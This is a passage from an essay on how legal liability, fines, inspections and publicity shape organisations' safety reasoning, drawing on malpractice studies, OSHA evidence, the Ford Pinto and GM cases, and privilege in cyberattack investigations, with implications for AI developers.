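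Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber avoided relying on self-reports by using an oddity of American military law. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but family members treated there could. Both groups could sue over negligent treatment in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared the care these groups received. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

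A study published in 2019 found suggestive evidence that spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when the patient could not sue. It did not detect any harm to patients from the cheaper care.

The 93% and 5% figures are compatible because Studdert and colleagues counted doctors who ever practised defensively, even those who order just one needless scan a month, while Frakes and Gruber measured how much difference lawsuits made overall. Together, the studies suggest that nearly all of these doctors sometimes calculated, but that the calculation changed only a small part of what they did.

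So far as the data show, soldiers, who could not sue, fared no worse than patients who could. If fear of lawsuits were the main thing keeping doctors careful, soldiers should have fared worse, so professional norms seem to have mattered most. However, the doctors who treated soldiers had trained in a profession shaped by malpractice law and, often on the same day, also treated patients who could sue. They may have brought the same habits to everyone.

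When a family sues over care in a military hospital, it sues the federal government, and the doctor does not pay. Employees of an AI company are in much the same position, so the 5% figure is probably a better guide to their behaviour than a study of doctors who fear for their own savings would be. A malpractice claim can still damage a military doctor's career, however.

### Does tort liability improve safety?

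If lawsuits make doctors spend more without helping patients, liability may not make anyone safer. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, raises this objection to AI liability in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against catastrophic risks, and says that empirical evidence supports him. According to Ball, the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend to disregard them instead of investing in precautions.

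Ball also warns in the same essay that liability could bring the dynamism of the American software industry to a halt. The Pennsylvania survey shows how a threat too weak to produce precautions could still stop innovation, since doctors who fear lawsuits may drop a procedure instead of finding a safer way to do it. Similarly, a company that cannot tell which precautions would satisfy a court may find it easier to withdraw a useful product than to improve it.

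Most research on malpractice law examines changes in the amount of money at stake, often caps on damages for pain and suffering. Doctors carry insurance, and insurers rarely adjust a premium much for one doctor's record, so a cap changes little for the individual doctor. A study that finds no effect from a cap shows that somewhat less liability works about as well as somewhat more, but it doesn't show what would happen if there were no liability at all.

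Researchers disagree about whether caps on malpractice damages affect the quality of care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, and found that patient safety in their hospitals gradually worsened relative to comparison states. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, using different data, found no sign that caps reduced the quality of care. This disagreement makes it hard to say whether malpractice law works.

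Frakes and Jena's more useful finding concerns states that switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by national standards. Where the new standard required better care, the quality of treatment seemed to improve. This fits Cooter's view that changing what the law requires matters more than changing the size of the sanction.

For AI, this suggests that what courts count as reasonable testing may matter more than how much they award in damages. But medicine had national standards for the law to adopt, and frontier AI has few, so negligence law cannot yet move companies towards a clear standard.

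The reply is much weaker for catastrophes. Researchers can compare hospital mistakes before and after a reform because there are enough of them each year to count, but they can't do this for disasters that have not happened. Theory also favours Ball here, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Defenders of liability can still argue that a weak incentive is better than none, and that a developer has no financial reason to prevent the next loss if the victim bears all of this one.

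That defence assumes that liability does not weaken any other motive. In the earlier worked example, a penalty reduced total restraint whenever the expected penalty was smaller than the fall in moral reluctance. If Ball is right that liability adds little deterrence against catastrophe, even a small amount of crowding out could leave a developer less careful than before. But if he is also right that this is because managers put the risk aside, there may be little crowding out, since those managers are not calculating what the risk would cost them.

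For ordinary harms, Ball proposes contracts that AI systems would negotiate, with a shield against tort claims for companies that take part. For catastrophic risks, he suggests technical standards or collective insurance like that for nuclear power. Under these schemes, companies would still calculate, but about the terms of a contract or a standard instead of a jury's verdict.

### Random inspections and bad publicity

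*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* describes evidence that companies respond to risks and rewards, but less to legal threats than the classic model of deterrence suggests. Under that model, safety regulators' fines should deter companies easily, because companies exist to pursue profits and their executives have a lot to lose.

Most enforcement records are hard to interpret because regulators do not choose their targets at random. They visit companies that already look dangerous, so inspected companies may have worse records afterwards than others even if inspections help. Inspections can also look more effective than they are, because a factory inspected after an unusually bad year will probably improve the next year anyway.

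David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem by studying California, where the state's workplace safety agency had randomly picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. They reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales.

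This is some of the best evidence that enforcement can make real workplaces safer. If crowding out had outweighed the other effects of inspections, injuries would have risen. But inspections do more than impose fines. An inspector may point out an unguarded machine that the owner had never noticed, and a visit reminds everyone that safety is important. It is therefore unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from penalties.

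The fall in injuries also doesn't show how the owners reasoned. One might have fitted the guard to avoid a second fine, and another because she was horrified to learn how close someone had come to losing a hand, but injuries would fall by the same amount in both workplaces. An owner who cared about her workers before the visit and thought only about fines afterwards would still count as a success, as long as the guard was in place.

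The uninspected employers also faced penalties if an inspector came, so the study measures the effect of making an existing threat more real. It does not test introducing a small penalty where there was none, which backfired in the pollution experiments and the Haifa day-care centres.

Johnson then studied publicity. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off of roughly $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cut-off had committed similar violations and paid similar fines, but only those above it appeared in press releases. By comparing what happened around the two groups, Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine.

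*Regulation by Shaming* (2020) reports that after OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a press release about one workplace's violations, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations in later inspections. Injuries also fell. According to the paper, OSHA would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

This effect is strikingly large, given that nobody's fine had gone up. It is consistent with the vignette surveys, in which fear of losing other people's respect restrained managers at least as much as fear of the law. It also fits Sooy's finding that people who expected social harm from a sanction were more likely to exceed the minimum.

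However, publicity could work through either ethical or calculative reasoning. Employers may have read the press release as a sign that the community condemns unsafe work, as expressive theories of law predict. Or they may have worried about losing customers and staff, or realised that inspectors were active nearby. Johnson's records cannot separate these explanations, because a manager might fix the same scaffolding out of shame or out of fear for her firm's reputation.

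This result is a reason not to judge a $1 million fine against an AI company by its amount alone. The first fine against a leading developer would get far more attention than a press release about a local builder. But publicity may work partly by telling readers something new about an employer they know. AI developers already receive heavy press coverage, so one more critical story might teach their customers very little.

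### What happens across many companies

The evidence for deterrence looks weaker for whole companies than for individual workplaces. In *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007) studied companies that had broken environmental law and found little evidence that either punishment or cooperative measures deterred them. In their review of earlier work, they note that studies of individual plants more often find that monitoring and enforcement reduce later violations. They also cite Mark Cohen's research on oil spills, which found that the frequency of Coast Guard inspections mattered more than the severity of sanctions. This is consistent with the view Becker attributed to experienced judges.

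Distance may be one reason for the difference. A plant manager meets the inspector and can fix the leaking valve, while executives at headquarters may see a fine as a line in the legal budget. At an AI developer, the people who decide on a release may work in the same building as those who ran the tests, but a fine would still reach them through the legal department.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the broadest review, combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorted the studies by whether they tested laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, or several of these at once. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of approaches did better than single ones.

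This is far from the large average effect that Balliet and colleagues found in laboratory experiments. Laboratory punishment is usually quick and certain, and it falls on the person who misbehaved. A company may wait years for a penalty that its shareholders then pay, so the laboratory average poorly predicts how a fine will affect it.

The weak result for punitive sanctions is consistent with no effect, a modest effect, or crowding out. A review can miss a modest effect when it has few studies and they measure different things. The average could also be near zero because fines deterred some managers and made others less scrupulous, or because nobody noticed the fines. To tell these last two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what managers thought before and after the penalty, and company records do not include that.

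The success of combined approaches is mildly encouraging for AI, because the state laws do not rely on fines alone. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are those laws' closest equivalent to the inspections that reduced injuries in California. An auditor who asks why a worrying test result was not escalated might lead the company's engineers to think about the people at risk, or about how to word the next report to avoid such questions.

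## Case reports of companies that priced safety

Lawsuits can reveal some of the reasoning that enforcement records leave out, because courts make companies hand over internal documents and make their engineers testify. In the most famous such document, Ford's analysts priced a human life at $200,000. Ford was then selling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision.

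Most of the popular story about the Ford Pinto is wrong. In that story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair and left the car as it was, which would be a very clear case of calculative reasoning about liability.

### What the memorandum was for

Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) summarizes the memorandum's cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the good and bad effects of a measure in money and compares the totals.

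| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change to cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

The heading refers to a rollover test, so the analysis covered fuel leaks from overturned cars, whereas the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end collisions. Law professor Gary Schwartz set out the document's history in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's analysts wrote the document for the federal car safety regulator in 1973, when the Pinto had already been on sale for about three years. It argued against a proposed rule and covered vehicles from every manufacturer.

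The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, mostly in the victim's lost future productivity, not Ford's prediction of what it would have to pay in court. The memorandum therefore includes no expected penalty. It covers everyone's losses, although Ford had an obvious interest in the answer.

The result depended heavily on the dollar value assigned to each death. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have matched the costs at about $690,000 per death, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now uses a value above $13 million, which would have made the same analysis support the rule Ford was opposing.

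### What the trial showed

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car ran into it. The Pinto caught fire, killing its driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Grimshaw's compensation came to $2,516,000 and the Gray family's to $559,680. The jury also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

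Ford's crash tests had shown that a crash at 21 miles per hour could puncture the tank. The judges listed remedies costing between $1.80 and $9.95 a car, and a combination costing $15.30 that would have kept the tank safe in a crash like Grimshaw's. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money.

The judges quoted at length from a document other than the famous memorandum, a report that Ford managers discussed in April 1971 on how to meet fuel-tank standards that the government was expected to introduce. The report recommended waiting until 1976 to add a protective "flak suit" or a bladder to the tanks of all affected cars, which would save $10.9 million. The quoted passage puts no dollar value on deaths or injuries and deals only with the cheapest way to meet a future rule on time.

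The judges nevertheless described Ford's reasoning as "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The reasoning in this passage may have been worse than that, because it covered only the engineering, the rule and the cost, and left out human lives altogether.

The court's account calls for some caution because the appeal judges had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the side that had won at trial. Copp, the plaintiffs' main witness on what management knew, told Schwartz that he had also been a major source for the magazine article that made the Pinto infamous. Schwartz accepted that Ford had rejected safer designs partly because of their cost, but he thought the car's reputation as a uniquely deadly firetrap was undeserved.

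The accident figures mostly support him. Danley (2005) reports in *Polishing up the Pinto* that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars a year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. Its overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for its class in 1975 and 4.7% below in 1976. But its death rate from rear-end crashes with fire, the type of accident at issue, was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is rough because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and some later Pintos that Ford had already improved.

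The Pinto's rivals also had weak tanks. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran cars into the backs of parked 1973 models at just under 40 miles per hour, both the Pinto and the Chevrolet Vega leaked fuel.

It is unclear whether anyone chose to sell a dangerous car. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue from original documents and interviews that no one ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the Pinto was a routine outcome of separate units within the organisation. The court record fits this account better than one might expect. Engineers signed off their own components to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs, until the whole car reached the vice-presidents. Two engineers told Copp that they were worried about the tank, but that management would not change the design if doing so cost money.

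### The penalties Ford faced

The Pinto case can't show that a fine turned an ethical decision into a calculative one, because Ford faced little or no federal fine. The federal rear-impact standard did not apply to Pintos built before the 1977 model year. Even for breaches of standards already in force, the maximum federal fine was $1,000 a vehicle and $800,000 for a related series of violations. Ford could be sued, as AI developers can, but the case doesn't show whether this changed its reasoning, because nobody compared Ford with a similar company that could not be sued.

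Ford argued that $3.5 million was excessive because it far exceeded these fines. The California Court of Appeal held instead that the fines were too weak to deter a large manufacturer, so punitive damages had to be large enough to do so. It added that an award a company could write off as a business cost would have no deterrent effect.

By that standard, $3.5 million was rather low. On the judges' own figures, it was about 0.36% of Ford's net income for 1976, or 31 hours of profit, though they misplaced a decimal point and put it at about 0.03%. It was also less than a third of the $10.9 million Ford expected to save by waiting, so this award alone did not take away the gain. Other victims could sue too, so the total bill might still have exceeded the saving.

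A much smaller penalty worried Ford a great deal. In 1978 three teenage girls died after a van hit their Pinto in Indiana, and a grand jury charged the company with reckless homicide. Richard Epstein, a law professor, pointed out in 1980 that the fine on conviction would have been only $30,000. Ford hired a former Watergate prosecutor to lead its defence and won an acquittal. The company clearly did not treat a conviction as a $30,000 expense, but its fear of the verdict was not necessarily moral, because a conviction could have encouraged other prosecutions and helped people who were suing Ford.

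### The man who handled the recalls

Dennis Gioia became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973, responsible for spotting dangerous faults in cars already on the road. He had protested against the Vietnam War and joined Ford hoping to make business more responsible from the inside. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013), first published in 1992, he tried to explain why he had twice voted against recalling the Pinto.

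Reports of burning Pintos reached Gioia slowly. He then saw the remains of one at a Ford depot and was so revolted that he put the car forward for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. When the office later learned of the crash tests, it compared the Pinto with competitors and found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and Gioia again voted against a recall.

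He writes that before joining Ford he would have said the company had an ethical duty to recall the car, and that after leaving he taught his students that it did. While he worked there, he felt no strong obligation to recall it and remembers "no strong *ethical* overtones to the case whatsoever". He owned a Pinto during that time and later sold it to his sister.

Gioia considers several explanations, including weak principles, pressure to conform and a personal version of cost-benefit analysis. He prefers one based on "scripts", which are learned routines for recognising a situation and responding to it. When following his script for recalls, he looked for frequent failures or a directly traceable cause. The Pinto reports showed neither, so he passed over them. The script did not include asking what Ford owed its customers.

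He depended on the script because of his workload. He had inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them for safety, and he sometimes confused the facts of one with another. But his workload explains his response to the early reports better than it explains the votes. Routine seems a better explanation for the votes, because by then several people were discussing the Pinto, and they spent the time checking whether it met their usual criteria.

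Gioia's list does not include penalties, but they may still have had some influence. Ford's legal office had banned the word "problem" in public documents because it suggested an admission of fault, so staff had to write "condition" instead. A lawyer preparing a negligence defence might also compare the Pinto with rival cars. The criteria had to be affordable too, because Ford could not recall every car with a potential fault and stay in business. A company can calculate when it sets a threshold, and its employees can then apply the threshold without thinking about the cost or the victims. AI developers also set thresholds in advance, so a release meeting could go much like Gioia's.

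Gioia's account is valuable because people rarely describe such a decision from the inside, and he had little to gain from admitting that he voted against a recall. But it is one man's memory, published almost twenty years later. By then he was researching how people in organisations think, and he explained his behaviour with a theory from that field. For years he told students that he had made the right decision, then changed his mind. He had not helped design the Pinto, and he repeats the popular version of the cost-benefit memorandum, citing the press. But he owned a Pinto himself, which is harder to attribute to hindsight. This suggests that he didn't see the car as especially dangerous, and people who don't see a danger have nothing to reason about, ethically or otherwise.

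### General Motors and $2.40 a car

On Christmas Eve 1993, a drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind in Los Angeles. The fuel tank caught fire and burned six people, four of them children. In *Anderson v. General Motors* (1999), a jury awarded about $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to around $1 billion.

The plaintiffs relied on a memorandum that a General Motors engineer, Edward Ivey, had written in 1973. He assumed that fuel fires killed up to 500 people a year in the company's vehicles, valued each life at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million General Motors cars on the road:

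500 × $200,000 ÷ 41,000,000 ≈ $2.40 per car.

The plaintiffs said a safer design would have cost $8.59 a car. The parties disagreed about whether managers had ever used Ivey's estimate, so the two figures may not reflect a decision to let people burn, though together they look like one. Ivey had also added a warning that a human life was really beyond value, so an engineer can apparently make such an estimate and still believe this.

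Plaintiffs could have argued that the companies were careless without either memorandum. FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires*, an article about the verdict, mentions a 1961 patent, assigned to Ford, for a tank above and in front of the rear axle, where it was better protected. A jury might have condemned both designs on engineering evidence alone, so we can't tell from the verdicts how much the written calculations added to the awards.

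Juries in both cases set punitive damages at more than 40 times the compensation, which courts would be unlikely to allow today. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision Underlines the Importance of the Supreme Court's 2003 Pronouncements on Punitive Damages* describes how that ruling led a court to reverse its decision upholding a $290 million punitive award in another case against Ford. The limit protects companies from ruinous verdicts, but it also gives them a rough ceiling to use in calculations, so an AI developer's lawyers can estimate the worst punitive award more easily than Ford's could in 1978.

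### Do juries punish the calculation itself?

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how a company's decision to compare the cost of a safety change with the lives it would save affects punitive damages. Almost 500 jury-eligible adults read about a car maker that had not adopted a safer design, after which people burned to death. In some versions the company had made this comparison, and in others it had not. The mock jurors then decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much.

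Mock jurors tended to award higher damages against a company that had weighed risks and costs. Awards tended to be higher still if the company had placed a higher value on life, even though a higher value makes safety improvements easier to justify. Viscusi attributes this to jurors using the company's figure as a starting point and going above it to send a message.

The mock jurors read short descriptions, did not deliberate, and heard no lawyer explain why engineers make such comparisons. The effect could be smaller in a real trial, or a good plaintiff's lawyer could make it larger. The *Anderson* verdict suggests that a larger effect is realistic.

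American product law, however, can also give companies a reason to compare risks and benefits. Shortly before the *Grimshaw* jury reached its verdict, California's Supreme Court decided *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. Under one of the two tests in that case, a manufacturer whose design injures someone has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Danley reports Schwartz's view that the test encourages manufacturers to consider such trade-offs, but that many hesitate because jurors find them unconscionable. A company may therefore struggle to defend its design without such a comparison, even though a plaintiff could use the comparison as evidence against it.

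A simple model shows how this could make products less safe. Suppose that studying a hazard would let a company make a better choice and save it *S* in expected accident costs. If an accident happens anyway, which has probability *p*, the existence of the study adds *D* to the damages. Ignoring the cost of the study itself, a purely calculating company commissions it only if

*S* > *p* × *D*.

In an invented example, the study would save the company $5 million, but it would add $500 million to the award if an accident happened, which has a 2% chance. The expected cost of doing the study is $10 million, which exceeds the saving, so the company skips it even though it would have prevented some accidents.

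Liability can therefore discourage calculation as well as encourage it. A company that fears juries may weigh risks less, or weigh them without writing anything down. Neither would make its decisions more ethical. Gioia's colleagues did not price anyone's life when they voted on the Pinto, but they still decided against recalling it.

Large AI developers can less easily avoid analysis, because California's SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but they have some choice over its form. Lawyers who remember *Anderson* might prefer a sentence calling the remaining risk "acceptable" to a table of expected deaths, though outsiders would learn far more from the table about how the company decided.

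### Is it wrong to weigh lives against costs?

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis say that people who refuse to price lives end up doing so anyway. Any car could be made a little safer for a little more money, and at some point its maker stops. If it rejects a $137 million change that would save 180 lives, it has limited what it will spend to save them, even if nobody writes the limit down. Writing it down lets others challenge it and makes it easier to spend money where it saves the most people. Gioia similarly says that drivers accept some risk, and that he could have found moral grounds for recalling most of the vehicles on his list.

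Critics reply that a company may not trade a person's life for savings, at least without that person's agreement. Pinto buyers chose a cheap small car, but nobody told them what the crash tests had shown or asked whether they would pay $15.30 for a safer tank. On this view, a low death rate is no defence, because Ford owed each buyer a warning or a repair. They also distrust the numbers, because the company that saves the money usually chooses them. Even disinterested estimates can differ widely. According to Danley, the federal regulator estimated in 1983 that its fuel-tank standard had cut the fatality rate by 27%. A later official evaluation found no effect on deaths.

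Weighing safety against costs does not seem wrong in itself, since a hospital may compare two treatments by lives saved per dollar to help its patients. The objection is much stronger when a company keeps the savings and exposes other people to a danger they don't know about. According to the court, Ford did this with the Pinto. It would often be worse with an AI model, because the people harmed may never have bought the product.

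Even an impartial analyst may still get used to treating deaths as a line in a table. Early in his job, Gioia lay awake wondering whether he had left someone at risk, but the feeling soon faded. He attributes this to the number of cases he had to process, not to putting a price on lives.

### The cases nobody hears about

The Pinto and Malibu documents became public because people who were burned sued, and their lawyers selected pages to show juries. If a company had done the same kind of analysis and then paid for the safer tank, it would have had fewer accidents and probably no famous trial. A company that never considered the tank's safety could still have been sued, but there would have been no shocking memorandum for reporters to quote.

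This selection can make analysis look harmful even when it makes products safer. Suppose 1,000 companies analyse a hazard and 950 of them fix it, while another 1,000 don't analyse it and 900 of them fix it. Analysis has then halved the number of dangerous products, from 100 to 50. But if reporters cover only the lawsuits that reveal a damning calculation, every company in the news will have done the analysis.

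The real proportions are unknown and could just as well be the reverse. Estimating them would require files from companies that nobody sued, and those companies have no reason to release them. Gioia's account has the same selection bias, because he handled dozens of safety recalls at Ford and wrote about the car that had become notorious.

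## How liability changes what staff investigate and write down

Lawyers could show juries what engineers at Ford and General Motors knew about fuel fires because the engineers had written it down. A company that expects lawsuits can ask its staff to write less or to look less closely. Its products could then become more dangerous without any change in its staff's values, because an engineer who wants to protect people still has to know what threatens them. The most detailed evidence of this practice comes from companies whose computers have been hacked.

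*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews about how legal privilege affects investigations of cyberattacks. The interviewees included lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the technicians who work out how an attacker got in. Legal privilege keeps some communications with lawyers, and some work done for litigation, out of court. If a hacked company hires technicians itself, anyone who sues it can usually demand to see what they wrote, but their work may stay confidential if the company's lawyer hires them to help her give legal advice.

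### After a cyberattack

The victim of a cyberattack often calls a lawyer first. One investigator said that many of the emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies connect directly to a law firm rather than the insurer. When victims call another investigator's firm directly, it now tells them to go through a lawyer.

The lawyer then hires the investigators, usually under a contract that the client also signs. Several lawyers preferred investigators who had never worked for the client, because a court might treat a familiar firm's work as ordinary business advice. Their better reason was that a firm that had been guarding the network might play down its own mistakes. But new investigators have to learn how the network works while trying to find out how far the attacker got.

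A few law firms handle a large volume of cases, so investigators can't risk upsetting them. Investigators were wary of proposing tests the lawyer had not asked for, and one described the lawyer as "the most important client".

Lawyers also control who talks to whom. Some wanted a copy of every email between the investigators and the client, and most limited strategic discussions to a few decision-makers. Technical staff often had to leave a call as soon as they had passed on what they knew. One investigator complained that evidence can vanish while a question passes through the lawyer to the client and back.

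The biggest change is to the investigators' final report. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged one, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write, and one lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days on the wording of one report because the lawyers did not want it to call a particular server vulnerable.

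Several lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. Suppose a report lists nine improvements and the client makes three. If a later attack succeeds because of one of the other six, the list becomes evidence against the client. Lawyers therefore prefer to have investigators give the advice by phone, or to summarise it in their own memo. Investigators said lawyers often made mistakes or left things out when they passed the advice on.

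The company then has trouble learning from the attack. One investigator pointed out that a client who has to block 7,000 internet addresses needs the list in writing. Staff who heard the advice leave for other jobs, and IT managers who want money for better security have no document to show their executives. Lawyers were also less likely to want a report when the investigation found terrible security, so companies keep poorer records of the serious failures they most need to learn from.

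Insurers and regulators learn even less. Insurers almost never see the investigators' written findings, and one regulator had mostly stopped asking whether a report existed, because there usually wasn't one.

Everyone in this chain can still care about safety. An investigator may badly want the client to fix its network but still leave out the advice, because the lawyer decides who gets the next job. The lawyer's calculations on her client's behalf determine what everyone else gets to read, so the client's engineers may think as ethically as ever but with worse information.

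### How far the interviews reach

Schwarcz and colleagues contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 public lists of lawyers approved by cyber insurers. They added other firms with a reputation in the field and people their interviewees recommended. They conducted the interviews by video between 2020 and 2022, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They took notes instead of recording because early conversations suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or drive them away. They later sent all participants a summary of the findings and made only minor changes in response.

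Interviewing is a good way to learn how the process works, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also did not interview the hacked companies' general counsels. Some of the complaints came from investigators, who have a professional interest in writing reports and perhaps in blaming lawyers for a poor investigation. Nobody measured whether companies without a report later suffered more attacks.

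Lawyers' reaction to a court ruling is the best sign that fear of disclosure drives these habits. In 2019 hackers stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers. The bank's lawyers directed an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which wrote a full report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give that report to the people suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the threat of litigation. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and that at most 25% have since.

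The ruling made it more likely that plaintiffs would read a report, but did not change how much a hacked company could owe. If the lawyer's figures are right, the change in disclosure alone greatly changed behaviour. But the figures are one person's estimates, and many of the lawyers thought the ruling was wrong.

The lawyers may also have overestimated the danger. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and judges often refuse to keep the documents confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that some firms stress privilege because it keeps lawyers in charge of a profitable business. If so, a fairly small expected penalty had a large effect on record-keeping because the lawyers giving the advice benefit when clients worry about the penalty.

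Liability interferes much less with security work before an attack than after one. Companies test their networks and hire outsiders to look for weaknesses, although privilege rarely covers this work. Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one lawyer had a particularly bad assessment left as a draft. But most interviewees thought the benefits of looking for weaknesses far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would later use the results.

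This matters for AI because a release decision comes before any harm. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is more like testing a network before an attack than investigating the attack afterwards, so the study gives some reason to expect that liability would not change most of this testing. But one lawyer was not worried about security assessments because they rarely find the weakness that an attacker later uses. A test in which a model helps a simulated attacker is much closer to the harm that a victim would sue over. AI developers may therefore have more to fear from their test results than other companies do from a network assessment.

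### The words General Motors avoided

General Motors took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million small cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip into the off or accessory position, stalling the car and disabling its power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. The company put the number of deaths at 13 in June 2014, when it released an internal investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas. According to Michigan Public (2014), he interviewed 230 employees and reviewed 41 million documents.

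Valukas found that the company had taught staff how to write about safety. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation that suggested these replacements:

| Word to avoid | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

Ford's legal office had also made Dennis Gioia's colleagues use "condition" instead of "problem". An engineer who reads that a switch "does not perform to design" learns that something is wrong, but not whether the fault could kill anyone.

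GM employees were already avoiding certain words before the presentation. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that an early draft of a bulletin about the switch said the cars could "stall", but the version GM sent to dealers and the federal regulator in December 2005 left the word out. Employees avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention, so fear of lawsuits was not their only motive.

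Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that a number of GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Valukas treated this belief as something of an urban myth, so a rumour about what lawyers want can evidently stop staff from taking notes as well as an instruction can.

The GM case does not establish that franker language would have led to an earlier recall, because the company made plenty of other mistakes. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) mentions a safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, and lawyers who failed to act on warnings that GM could owe punitive damages. Those warnings complicate the argument against liability, since the threat of lawsuits did lead someone to tell the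 company that it was in serious trouble.

Valukas was not neutral either, because he chaired a law firm that worked for GM. Valukas (2014) claims legal privilege for the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* itself. According to an article in Time, Clarence Ditlow, the head of the Center for Auto Safety, called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash". He objected that it blamed incompetent engineers, lawyers and middle managers for what he saw as a problem with the company's culture. The findings about language embarrassed GM, so they are easier to trust than those that clear senior executives.

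### Privacy officers who did more than the minimum

The interview evidence is mixed. Legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at large companies for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). Some of the officers credited the law with moving their companies beyond box-ticking. They cited the US Federal Trade Commission's power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without first writing a detailed rule, and state laws requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data.

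A broad standard can have this effect because a company cannot meet it by completing a checklist. To work out whether the Commission might find a new product unfair, a privacy officer has to ask what customers expect and how the product might hurt them. Active enforcement also gives executives a reason to listen to her. She may be thinking about the company's reputation as much as about its customers, so this isn't necessarily ethical reasoning, but it brings the people at risk into the discussion.

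Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Their companies were probably better than average, and people in a new profession have reason to describe their work as more than paperwork. The interviews therefore support the claim that enforcement can encourage deeper thinking more strongly than the claim that it usually does.

They are also compatible with the interviews about cyberattacks. Privacy officers were uncertain about what the law required, which gave them a reason to investigate. The breach lawyers were uncertain about who would read the investigation, so they discouraged written reports. An AI developer facing a negligence suit would have both kinds of uncertainty, because it would not know how much testing a jury would consider reasonable or which test results the jury would see.

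### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan expects the second kind of uncertainty to do serious damage. He argues that the threat of lawsuits, even under the negligence rule he prefers, will discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing because society largely depends on developers to discover those risks. He thinks courts and legislatures cannot adequately solve the problem by changing the liability rules.

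Strict liability may only partly remove a developer's reason to avoid investigating or recording dangers. Under that rule, whether the developer owes compensation no longer depends on a memo showing that it ignored a danger. The developer also has a reason to study its model, because preventing harm saves it money. But the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer's own research may supply that proof.

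The developer of an open-weights model, for example, publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer cannot see how they use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals who use the model will cause $100 million of damage, and that victims could trace 5% of it to the model. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $5 million.

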